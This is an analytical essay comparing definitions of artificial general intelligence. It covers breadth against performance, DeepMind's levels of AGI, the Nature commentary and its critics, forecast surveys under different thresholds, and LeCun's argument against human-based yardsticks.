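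They also compare progress from subhuman to superhuman intelligence to climbing a mountain, with human level as a point on the way up, and say there is no "well-defined summit or three-quarters mark". But once people agree on a list of domains and a human standard for each, one point on the climb is well defined. A system that just meets every standard is at human level, however the domains are weighted. The weights still determine how far below human level a system with some weaknesses is, so GPT-5's 57% means it was 57% of the way to AGI only under one method of scoring.

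## Is AGI defined by breadth, by performance, or by both?

A score can show how broad a system is and how well it performs, but whether the system counts as an AGI depends on which of these the definition requires. Some writers say breadth is enough. Others define AGI by results, such as doing most paid work or passing a hard test. Google DeepMind requires both breadth and a stated level of performance.

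### Breadth alone

Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, another AI researcher, argued for defining AGI by breadth in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than a modern computer, but its users could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which let it do a wider range of tasks than earlier machines could. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected later models to improve on those of 2023 as later computers had improved on ENIAC, but they thought the 2023 models already had the key property, generality.

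The comparison shows that a machine can be general without being very good, but it helps less in deciding whether language models are general. Computer scientists call a computer general-purpose if it could run any program given enough memory and time. Nobody has an equally precise test for general intelligence.

In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) also defined AGI by generality but reached the opposite conclusion about the same models. He used the term for intelligence that is not tied to a specific set of tasks, can apply what it has learned in very different contexts, and interprets its tasks flexibly. This definition does not refer to human level. He thought language models were still narrow, even though their range was wider than any individual's. He called them "closed-scope" because they could do only the kinds of task that had examples on the internet. A hundred years ago,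 nobody knew how to do many of those tasks, so people must be able to go beyond the examples they start with.

AI has since produced work that was not on the internet. Genewein and colleagues list several examples, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. These examples are evidence that language models can do more than repeat what people already know. They do not settle Goertzel's question, because writing a new proof may still be the same kind of task as writing the proofs in the training data.

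"Breadth" can mean coverage, which is how many existing tasks a system can do, or generalization, which is how well it copes with new ones. An AI with the abilities of an ape would do well on generalization and badly on coverage. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that apes presumably have general intelligence "despite being bad at spelling". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had the opposite profile. It could attempt many kinds of written tasks, but Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) mention in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that it was unreliable even at simple arithmetic.

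Schneider uses "general intelligence" broadly enough to include chatbots. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain, she reserves "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from that of a normal human, which she takes to be the standard meaning of AGI. An artificial ape would be a general intelligence but not a strict AGI. Strict AGI therefore requires performance as well as breadth. A system has to do ordinary tasks about as well as people do, and it could fail to qualify if it did them so well that its behaviour was distinguishable from a human's.

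A system that does everything badly is the hardest case for defining AGI by breadth alone. A program that answered every request with random words would attempt every task, but nobody would call it an AGI. A definition based on breadth therefore needs a minimum standard of performance for each task. A definition based on generalization needs one too, since a system that responds to every new situation with a useless action has not coped with any of them.

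A definition that sets a minimum level of ability includes performance, so the dispute is over how high that minimum should be. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept a low minimum. In *Position*, the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's "levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object that a model is not yet good enough if it can write code or do mathematics but not reliably.

### Results first

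Other definitions start from what a system can achieve. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work". The best argument for this approach is that people mostly care about AGI because of its effects on jobs, science and security, and those depend on what a system does. Such definitions also need no theory of intelligence, and we can at least try to measure economic value.

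Some people prefer a single demanding test. The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn that into $1 million within several months, as a test of what he calls "artificial capable intelligence". It would be a poor test of AGI, because a program that was brilliant only at trading shares might pass it. The older Turing test asks whether a person can tell a machine's written conversation from a human's. Morris and colleagues say that modern language models pass some versions of it, and that in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool.

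A set of varied tests is harder to pass by specializing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of claims that AGI has arrived, proposed five:

- understanding a film
- understanding a novel
- cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen
- writing a 10,000-line program without bugs
- converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols

No narrow program could do all of these, but five narrow programs might do one each.

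The same problem affects definitions of AGI based on economic output. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, includes 232 work activities. Suppose engineers wrote a program for each activity that did it as well as a professional. Together the programs might do most paid work, but each would be as narrow as a chess engine.

Whether this collection could do people's jobs depends on who coordinates it. Most jobs combine many activities, so someone has to divide up the work, choose the right programs and put the results together. If people do this, the programs are not doing the whole job. If another program does it, that program needs a good deal of information about every job, and the collection begins to look like a general system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends evaluating a system as a whole, including its built-in tools and modules, so by that standard it does not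 matter that the parts are narrow. The paper points out that the human brain also has modules.

The collection still cannot learn. If a new occupation appeared, people could train for it, but the collection could not do it until engineers wrote another program. If enough new occupations appeared, the collection would no longer do most paid work and would stop being an AGI, even though its programs had not changed. A definition by output can avoid this by also requiring the ability to learn new work, but then it is partly a definition by breadth.

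Morris and colleagues have two further objections to OpenAI's approach. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value. Also, a system can produce value only when it is in use, and laws or public opinion might prevent its use. They therefore prefer to judge a system by what it could do, whether or not it is in use. In their 2026 paper, they add that uneven systems might replace workers in particular sectors before any system reached the higher levels of AGI. If they are right, someone mainly interested in jobs has reason to pay attention before any system can do most of them.

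### The levels of AGI

The 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues contains the best-known definition of AGI that requires both breadth and performance. They divide systems into narrow ones, which perform a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and general ones, which perform a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They rate each kind from 0 to 5. The percentiles used in this scale compare systems only with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, the comparison group is people who are literate and fluent in English.

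| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
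| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

Level 0 is for things that are not AI. Morris and colleagues put calculators here to avoid calling them superhuman narrow AI. Mechanical Turk, a service that pays people to do small tasks online, is also at Level 0, but it counts as general because people do the work.

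Level 1, "Emerging", is the only level that compares AI with unskilled people. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI". They thought these chatbots could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but were still at the Emerging level for most tasks, including mathematics. The name is confusing because it could describe either a weak AGI or something that is not an AGI yet.

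Level 2 is a large step up, from an unskilled person to the median practitioner. Morris and colleagues say that "Competent AGI" most closely matches most earlier definitions of AGI and may bring rapid social change. They also place Watson at this level among narrow systems, although it beat the best human *Jeopardy!* players. Perhaps they had a wider range of questions in mind than the show's.

Morris and colleagues put the image generator DALL-E 2 at Level 3 because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. This does not follow their rule, which would compare it with people who can draw well. Level 4, which they originally called "Virtuoso", includes Deep Blue and AlphaGo, each of which beat a leading human player. The ratings of individual systems are approximate, and Morris and colleagues say exact ones would need a standard set of tests.

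One advantage of the scheme is that it accommodates several rival definitions. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging AGI and OpenAI's at Exceptional AGI. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree about what current systems can do but have different levels in mind. The scheme also suits people who doubt that AGI will arrive at a single moment. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time".

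Under this scheme, a general system must reach a given level on "most" tasks, but Morris and colleagues decline to specify what share that is. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally intelligent.

People are the hardest case for the scheme. A Competent AGI has to match the median practitioner in most of the listed tasks. No individual could do this if the list included translating Hungarian, reading X-rays, drafting contracts and hundreds of other specialized skills. It is odd that no person would qualify, since people are the standard example of general intelligence. Morris and colleagues could reply that they are defining a milestone for machines and do not need to define human intelligence. That is reasonable, but it means "general intelligence" in the name does not have its usual meaning.

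*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets a higher standard and adds autonomy as a third requirement. It requires an AGI to combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable humans. Aguirre argues that this combination would allow AI to replace people entirely. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately because people can give a very capable system little freedom to act. Both approaches are coherent. Aguirre's is more useful for identifying systems that might escape control, while Morris and colleagues' is more useful for describing what a system can do before anyone decides how to use it.

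### Newer versions

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, also requires both. It says an AGI has to match the "versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, which correspond to breadth and performance. In specialized work such as radiology, this standard is much easier to meet than the one Morris and colleagues use, because they compare systems with practitioners.

Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, whose authors include Morris and Legg. It supplements the levels by proposing a way to measure a system's abilities. It divides cognition into ten faculties:

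- perception
- generation, which includes producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving
- social cognition

Problem solving and social cognition are composites that draw on the other eight faculties. For each faculty, researchers would work out what percentage of a human sample the system outperforms. According to the paper, a system below the human median in any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, although even a good sample will miss some of the most capable people.

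This proposal sets a lower standard of performance than the levels, because it compares systems with adults who have finished secondary school instead of practitioners of each skill. But it requires more breadth, replacing "most" with "all", because a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. An average within a faculty can still hide a weakness, as it did in GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning.

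### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current AI already has general intelligence. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence requires enough breadth across domains and enough depth within them.
2. It does not require perfection or superintelligence, since we do not expect either from people.
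3. We should judge machines by the same kind of evidence that we use for people, which is what they can do.
4. By that evidence, the best language models have enough breadth and depth.
5. Therefore, they have general intelligence.

Erika Johnson, in a University of California article about the commentary, describes tiers of evidence for step 4. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that the best models have reached the expert tier. They do not think general intelligence requires the superhuman tier, which few people reach.

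Step 2 is convincing, because a standard that excluded nearly everyone would not be a standard for general intelligence. The difficulty is in step 4. We can safely assume that a person who wins an olympiad medal can also count the chairs in a photograph, so we can infer a lot about a person's other abilities from their expertise. We can't do the same with language models, which can do expert work and still fail at things most people find easy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about IQ tests, on which language models can score above the human average. At best, a high score correlates with certain other abilities in humans, and it may not do so in machines. But they also argue that surprising mistakes do not by themselves prove that a system lacks general intelligence.

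Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success at individual, often well-known tasks is not enough to show general intelligence, and that Chen and colleagues have changed the historical meaning of AGI. Capraro's summary, reported in the blog post *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), is that general intelligence originally meant robustness, generalization and reliability, that doing well on benchmarks is different from handling novelty, and that the same output can come from very different processes.

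The complaint about history is partly right. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* quotes the description of AGI from the book by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin that helped popularize the term. That description includes some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created, which is good support for including generalization. But it does not require human-level reliability, and other early users of the term understood it differently, so Chen and colleagues have not abandoned an agreed definition.

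Capraro's point about processes is a more basic objection, because it would apply however broad or capable a system was. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects on similar grounds, saying that the commentary relies on functionalism, the view that a mind is defined by how it works and behaves, whatever it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism can deny that a machine thinks even if it does everything a person does. But that dispute is about minds, and all three positions here define AGI by what a system can do.

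The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same. Schneider's distinction matters here because the evidence in *Nature* fairly strongly supports general intelligence, as opposed to narrow AI. It supports strict AGI much more weakly, since nobody would mistake a system with such uneven abilities for a normal person.

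### One uneven system, several verdicts

In their 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues measure unevenness by how many standard deviations a model is above or below the human average on each task. They illustrate this with two of Google's models from 2025:

| Model | Mathematics competition | Visual puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | +0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | +1.38 |

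Gemini 2.5 Pro was in about the top 3% at mathematics and the bottom 16% at visual puzzles. Its average score was above the human level, but its weaker score was not. For Gemini 3 Pro, both were above it. Two tasks are too few to measure breadth well, so this comparison is only an illustration. The human groups also differed, because the mathematics results come from people unusually good at the subject.

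A fuller example has to be imaginary. Suppose a system has the following results on a long list of cognitive tasks:

| Performance | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | 20% |
| 90th to 99th percentile | 20% |
| 50th to 90th percentile | 25% |
| Below the 50th percentile, but at least as good as an unskilled person | 25% |
| Worse than an unskilled person | 10% |

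It matches or beats the median practitioner at 65% of tasks and does at least as well as an unskilled person at 90%. The definitions give different verdicts:

| Definition | Is it an AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth as coverage, with a low minimum | Yes | It meets the minimum on 90% of tasks |
| Breadth as generalization | Unknown | The results do not include new kinds of task |
| Strict AGI | No | It is obviously unlike a normal person |
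| Most paid work | Depends | Its strengths may or may not be the skills that employers pay for |
| Competent AGI, if "most" means more than half | Yes | It reaches the level on 65% of tasks |
| Competent AGI, if "most" means 90% | No | It is only an Emerging AGI |
| Above the median in all ten faculties | Depends | Its weak tasks may be spread out or all in one faculty |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence at top human level | No | It is below the 99th percentile on 80% of tasks |

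This system's classification can change even within one definition. Morris and colleagues would call it a Competent AGI or only an Emerging AGI, depending on what percentage of tasks a system must perform at the Competent level. They have not set that percentage. In 2026 they also described the level of AGI as a "floor" of general capability, with a system's strengths as spikes above it. If the floor means the lowest result on any task, this system is not even an Emerging AGI, because it does worse than an unskilled person on a tenth of the tasks. If it means the level reached on most tasks, the classification again depends on the percentage.

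Definitions that require both breadth and performance would be clearer if they stated the required level and the share of tasks together, for example "the median practitioner's level on 90% of these tasks". We could then tell whether the imaginary system qualifies. To find out whether it could also learn a job that isn't on the list, someone would have to give it new kinds of work and see how well it learned them.

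## Must AGI surpass humans or only match them?

Some definitions of AGI require a system to outperform people, while others only require it to match them. These requirements differ less than they seem to, because a system that matches the median person at a task already outperforms about half of all people, and one that matches the 90th percentile outperforms about nine in ten.

### Superiority

The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The words "highly autonomous" exclude a system that needs constant instructions, however good its work is. "Most" allows for weaknesses, so a system could qualify without being able to repair a boiler. But "humans" could mean typical workers or the best ones, which are very different standards.

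OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which keeps the charter's requirement of superiority over humans but drops autonomy and the economic test. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that Sam Altman published in 2026 emphasize AGI less than the charter did.

AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, asks about "high-level machine intelligence" instead of AGI. It defines this as AI that can, without help, do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every" is much stricter than OpenAI's "most". The definition also requires lower cost, so a machine that did every task better than people but cost more would not qualify.

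The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a more exact definition. An AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Even here the wording varies, because a footnote summarizes the standard as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The 90th percentile is well below the top, since about 10,000 people in a profession of 100,000 are above it.

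### Parity

Most definitions used at Google DeepMind require AGI only to match humans, as in the 2025 statement's "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, usually describes AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. Taken literally, this is a much higher standard, because it includes abilities that very few people have, such as the ability to make a major discovery in physics.

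Genewein and colleagues equate their standard, the median human, with "Competent AGI" in the scheme by Morris and colleagues. But Morris and colleagues compare systems with *skilled* adults, so their standard is much harder to meet in specialized work.

"At least as capable" sets a minimum, so a system that is far better than people still qualifies. Every system that meets a superiority definition therefore also meets the parity one if both definitions use the same people and tasks. This may not hold if they use different people, because a system that outperforms the median adult at everything may not match any professional. Only a definition that requires humanlike behaviour, like Schneider's strict AGI, could exclude a system for being too good.

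### Would the first system to match people already surpass them?

One argument holds that the distinction between parity and superiority will not matter in practice:

1. A human-level AGI matches people at every cognitive task.
2. AI abilities improve unevenly, so they reach human level at different times.
3. An ability that reaches human level keeps improving and soon passes the best people.
4. Therefore, when the weakest ability reaches human level, most of the others will already be far above it.
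5. Therefore, the first system to match people at everything will surpass them at most things.

Genewein and colleagues accept something close to this conclusion. They point out that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Although they define AGI by the median person, they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.

An example shows how this could happen. Suppose there are ten tasks, and an AI reaches the median person's level at one more of them each year, starting in year 1. It overtakes the best person at each task three years after reaching the median. The table shows when it would meet four standards.

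| Standard | Year reached | Tasks at which it then surpasses the best person |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the median at six tasks | 6 | 3 |
| Surpasses the best person at six tasks | 9 | 6 |
| Matches the median at all ten tasks | 10 | 7 |
| Surpasses the best person at all ten tasks | 13 | 10 |

By the time the system matches the median person at all ten tasks, it already surpasses the best person at seven of them. It first surpassed the best person at six tasks a year earlier. A definition that requires parity at every task can therefore be harder to meet than one that requires superiority at only most tasks.

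The result depends heavily on premise 3. Go programs took about thirty years to go from beating beginners to beating the world's best players. If each of the ten abilities took thirty years to go from the median to the top, the system would still match the median in all ten in year 10, but it wouldn't surpass the best person at any of them until year 31.

Go may be a poor guide to current AI, because most of the thirty years of progress in Go came before modern machine learning. The uneven abilities of current models are better evidence for the argument. If a model is better than the best person at one task and worse than the median person at another, the gap between its abilities is wider than the gap between those two people. If its weak abilities reach human level while the gap stays that wide, its strong ones will be far above the human range.

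The argument also depends on premise 1, which is false under many parity definitions. Genewein and colleagues, for example, require the median level only on most tasks. If "most" means six out of ten, the example system qualifies in year 6, when it surpasses the best person at three tasks but is still below the median at four.

Averaging across abilities weakens the argument further. Suppose we measure each ability by how many years it is ahead of or behind the human median. The average reaches human level midway between years 5 and 6, when five abilities are below the median and five are above it, with only two surpassing the best person. The system is then "human-level" on average but could not replace an ordinary person at half of the tasks.

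### Equal to every expert

Another version of the argument concerns a system that equals the best expert in every field. Genewein and colleagues place such a system between their AGI and their ASI, though they accept that broad expert-level performance is arguably a form of superintelligence.

Suppose the best lawyer, the best doctor and the best engineer each score 100 in their own field and 20 in the other two. A system that scores 100 in all three fields ties with each person in that person's own field and beats them in the other two. Its average is 100, while theirs is about 47. It is reasonable to say that this system surpasses all three people, even though it would not count as AGI under a definition that required it to beat the best person in each field.

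But an organization that employs all three experts also scores 100 in every field, so the system only matches it. The system might do worse on a large project, where the lawyer, the doctor and the engineer can work at the same time. The argument therefore holds for individuals but not for groups, so the choice of reference group matters more here than the choice between "match" and "surpass".

One possible reply is that the system's owners could run several copies as a team. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and they set their standard at large groups of experts partly to avoid distinguishing individuals from collectives. Researchers would still need to test whether a team of copies equals a team of people, because the copies might all overlook the same mistake, whereas people with different training are more likely to catch each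 other's.

### The same work, but faster and cheaper

A system could also match people in the quality of its work and surpass them in other ways. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital systems that grow with more computing power:

- They can take in and produce information faster. Current language models can read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster, or work on more things in parallel.
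- They can have much larger working memories.
- They can move from one computer to another.
- Their owners can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned.
- Copies can share what they learn directly, without having to explain it to each other.

An AI system that only matched one good employee could still let its owner do far more work than any employee could, because the system could be copied. A person who learns a job can't pass that experience on to a thousand colleagues overnight. This advantage is superiority in quantity, which would not count under a definition based on the quality of single pieces of work. For example, a thousand copies of an average mathematician might check a great many proofs without ever having the idea for a new one.

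Price also affects when a system counts as AGI, because some definitions include it. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. Suppose a system did every job better than the best professionals but cost 80 times as much as they do. It would meet a parity definition with no price limit immediately. If its cost fell fourfold each year, it would cost five times as much as the professionals after two years, which is cheap enough for the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. It would become cheaper than people, as AI Impacts requires, during the fourth year, even though its abilities had not changed.

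### Why keep AGI and superintelligence apart?

The main reason to define AGI by parity with humans is that it leaves room for a stage before superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues want a clear step between AGI and superintelligence because they study how AI might get from one to the other. They discuss four routes: making AGI larger, finding a new kind of AI, combining many systems into a collective, and using AI to improve AI. If "AGI" meant a system that surpassed everyone at everything, they would need a new name for the starting point.

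An AI that only matched humans could still matter a great deal. A system that did most office work as well as the median employee, and no better, would make no discoveries that people couldn't make, but it could put many people out of work. It would not be an AGI under a strict superiority definition, so a government that waited for AGI before acting would act too late.

Separate terms also let us ask how long the interval between AGI and superintelligence will be. Some people expect it to be very short, because AGI could speed up AI research. Others expect shortages of computing power, data or good ideas to slow progress. Defining AGI so that the first one is already superintelligent would make the interval zero by definition, although its length is an empirical question. Genewein and colleagues think that AI may bring a series of large changes instead of a single one when AGI arrives. That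 possibility is hard to describe if one word covers every system from one that matches an average office worker to one that outperforms whole research fields.

One objection to parity definitions is that they make AGI sound tamer than it will be. "Human-level" suggests something like an ordinary colleague, but if the argument about uneven progress is right, the first AGI will be nothing like that. This is a good reason to say plainly that an AGI may be superhuman at many tasks, as Genewein and colleagues do. It is a weaker reason to merge the terms, because surpassing the best individual at seven tasks out of ten falls far short of outperforming large groups of experts at nearly all of them.

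### How thresholds change forecasts

Published forecasts for AGI differ by decades, and they rest on different definitions. The table includes two questions from Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, as they stood in July 2026. Each question sets a fixed list of tests that one system must pass, rather than requiring general parity with humans or superiority over them. The AI Impacts dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey.

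| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Median date | When people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass for a person in a written conversation, and pass tests of language, school mathematics and an old video game | August 2028 | By July 2026 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | Pass a longer and harder conversation test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a model car | October 2032 | By July 2026 |
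| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 | December 2024 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts, all occupations | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2098 | December 2024 |

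The fixed tests have the earliest dates, as we would expect, since a system could pass all of them without being able to do most jobs. The definitions do not explain the other dates in the table.

The AI Impacts date is five to eight years earlier than the institute's, even though doing every task better and more cheaply than people should be harder than meeting the institute's definition. That definition leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks in each job, and permits a much higher price. However, the institute requires the system to be on sale and asks when most of its panel will agree that AGI exists, and both conditions could add some delay. The 90th percentile may also be a higher standard than some AI Impacts respondents had in mind when they read "human workers".

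The institute's dates are also conditional. The median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and the median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. Combining these answers gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly, but it widens the gap with AI Impacts.

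The AI Impacts survey contains the clearest evidence that wording matters. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but it is 56 years later. AI Impacts asks different participants each question, so few of them could have noticed the conflict. According to Portfolio, the researchers do not know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and question format may contribute. Perhaps people picture surgeons and therapists when asked about "every occupation" but find "every task" more abstract.

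The statistical method also affects the forecasts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the earlier rounds of the survey. When he pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, he got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, a wide range that a single median date doesn't show.

The respondents also differ. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Portfolio notes that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. The Forecasting Research Institute used a panel of selected experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to do so.

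When the surveys were conducted also matters. The AI Impacts forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2059 in the 2022 round to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, although the definition stayed the same. Its latest respondents answered in December 2024, so they could not consider progress in 2025 and 2026. The institute's panel answered much later but may still be too cautious. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete with 80% reliability software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. Software is only one of the occupations in the institute's definition, though, and progress there may not carry over to the others.

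The PYMNTS headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* presents the 2023 survey's date for machines surpassing people at every task as a date for matching them. The mistake is understandable, since AI Impacts puts these results under the heading "Timing of human-level performance". But machines should match people at every task before they surpass them at every task, so the same researchers would presumably have given an earlier date for parity.

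Asking the same people about two thresholds is a fairer test of how much the threshold matters. The news site Cybernews did this with 103 AI researchers in October 2026, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports. To count as AGI, a system had to perform at least as well as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not originally trained for. To count as ASI, it had to be considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of fields. About 22% of the researchers said that AGI already existed, but only 6% said so of ASI. Just over half thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 69.6% thought ASI would, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The sample is small, so the 22% represents only about 23 people and the 6% only six. The two definitions also differ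 in both whom they compare the system with and the margin they require, so the poll can't separate the effect of "match" from that of "surpass".

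## Should humans be the yardstick at all?

Whether AGI has to match people or surpass them, most definitions measure it against people. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think this is a mistake and want researchers to stop aiming for AGI. The group includes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Their argument is roughly as follows:

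1. People are specialized. They are good at the tasks that mattered for their survival and bad at most others.
2. A definition of AGI based on human abilities therefore does not describe a general system.
3. A definition that demands ability at every possible task describes something nobody can build, because of the No Free Lunch theorem.
4. Every definition of AGI either limits the tasks or demands all of them.
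5. Therefore, AGI is a bad goal.
6. With limited resources, specialized systems outperform general ones.
7. Therefore, researchers should aim for AI that can quickly learn to specialize, which the paper calls "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI).

### Are people specialized?

The paper's main example is Magnus Carlsen. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that he is clearly not good at chess compared with the best computers, and only seems good because other people are so much worse. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that people are weak at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through the many ways a game could continue.

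The example shows that "good at chess" always involves a comparison. This also applies to computers, since even a strong engine can make mistakes in endgames that a tablebase plays perfectly. But the example does not show that people are specialized, because it concerns Carlsen's performance at only one task. A person who does a thousand different things has a wide range, even if a machine built for each task does it better.

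Tasks that people can't learn at all are better evidence. Goldfeder and colleagues give echolocation as an example. Chollet adds that people are excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that our plans also depend on our surroundings, and that almost all of them would quickly fail in the deep sea or interstellar space.

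Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. The human body evolved for life on the African savanna, yet people can climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball. They would also die almost anywhere else in the universe. He concludes that our bodies and minds are general "only in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms.

It is a contradiction only if "general" means "unlimited", and it usually doesn't. A general hospital can't treat every disease, and a general-purpose computer has limited memory. Both are called general because their range is wide compared with a specialist's. Step 4 leaves out the possibility that a definition can require a wide range of tasks without requiring all of them.

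Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that it is circular to define generality in human terms and then present humanity as the best example of it. This is a good objection to using the definition as proof that people are general, but not to using people as a unit of measurement. James Watt based horsepower on the work of a horse, so we can't use the unit to prove that horses are powerful, but learning that an engine has fifty horsepower is still informative.

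### General or universal?

Demis Hassabis replied to LeCun's podcast remarks in December 2025, before the paper appeared. He said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk, head of the AI company xAI, agreed. Universal intelligence is the ability to do well in every environment a computer could simulate, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. According to The Decoder, Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialize somewhat in what it is learning. He called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and current AI models come close to this because both are approximately Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

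Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. With enough time and memory, the ENIAC of 1945 could have run any program, including one that learns, but nobody thinks it was as intelligent as a person.

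Goldfeder and colleagues' standard is too hard. Suppose that solving a problem means giving the correct yes-or-no answer for every combination of forty yes-or-no facts. There are about a trillion combinations, so writing down all the answers takes 137 gigabytes. For almost all such problems, the answers follow no pattern, so they can't be described in much less space. Most of our blind spots are therefore problems that nobody has any reason to solve, and any finite machine has nearly all of them too.

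Hassabis made a better argument when he said it was amazing that people could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. People also built the engines that beat Carlsen. These inventions are evidence of the breadth of human intelligence, whether or not the brain resembles a Turing machine.

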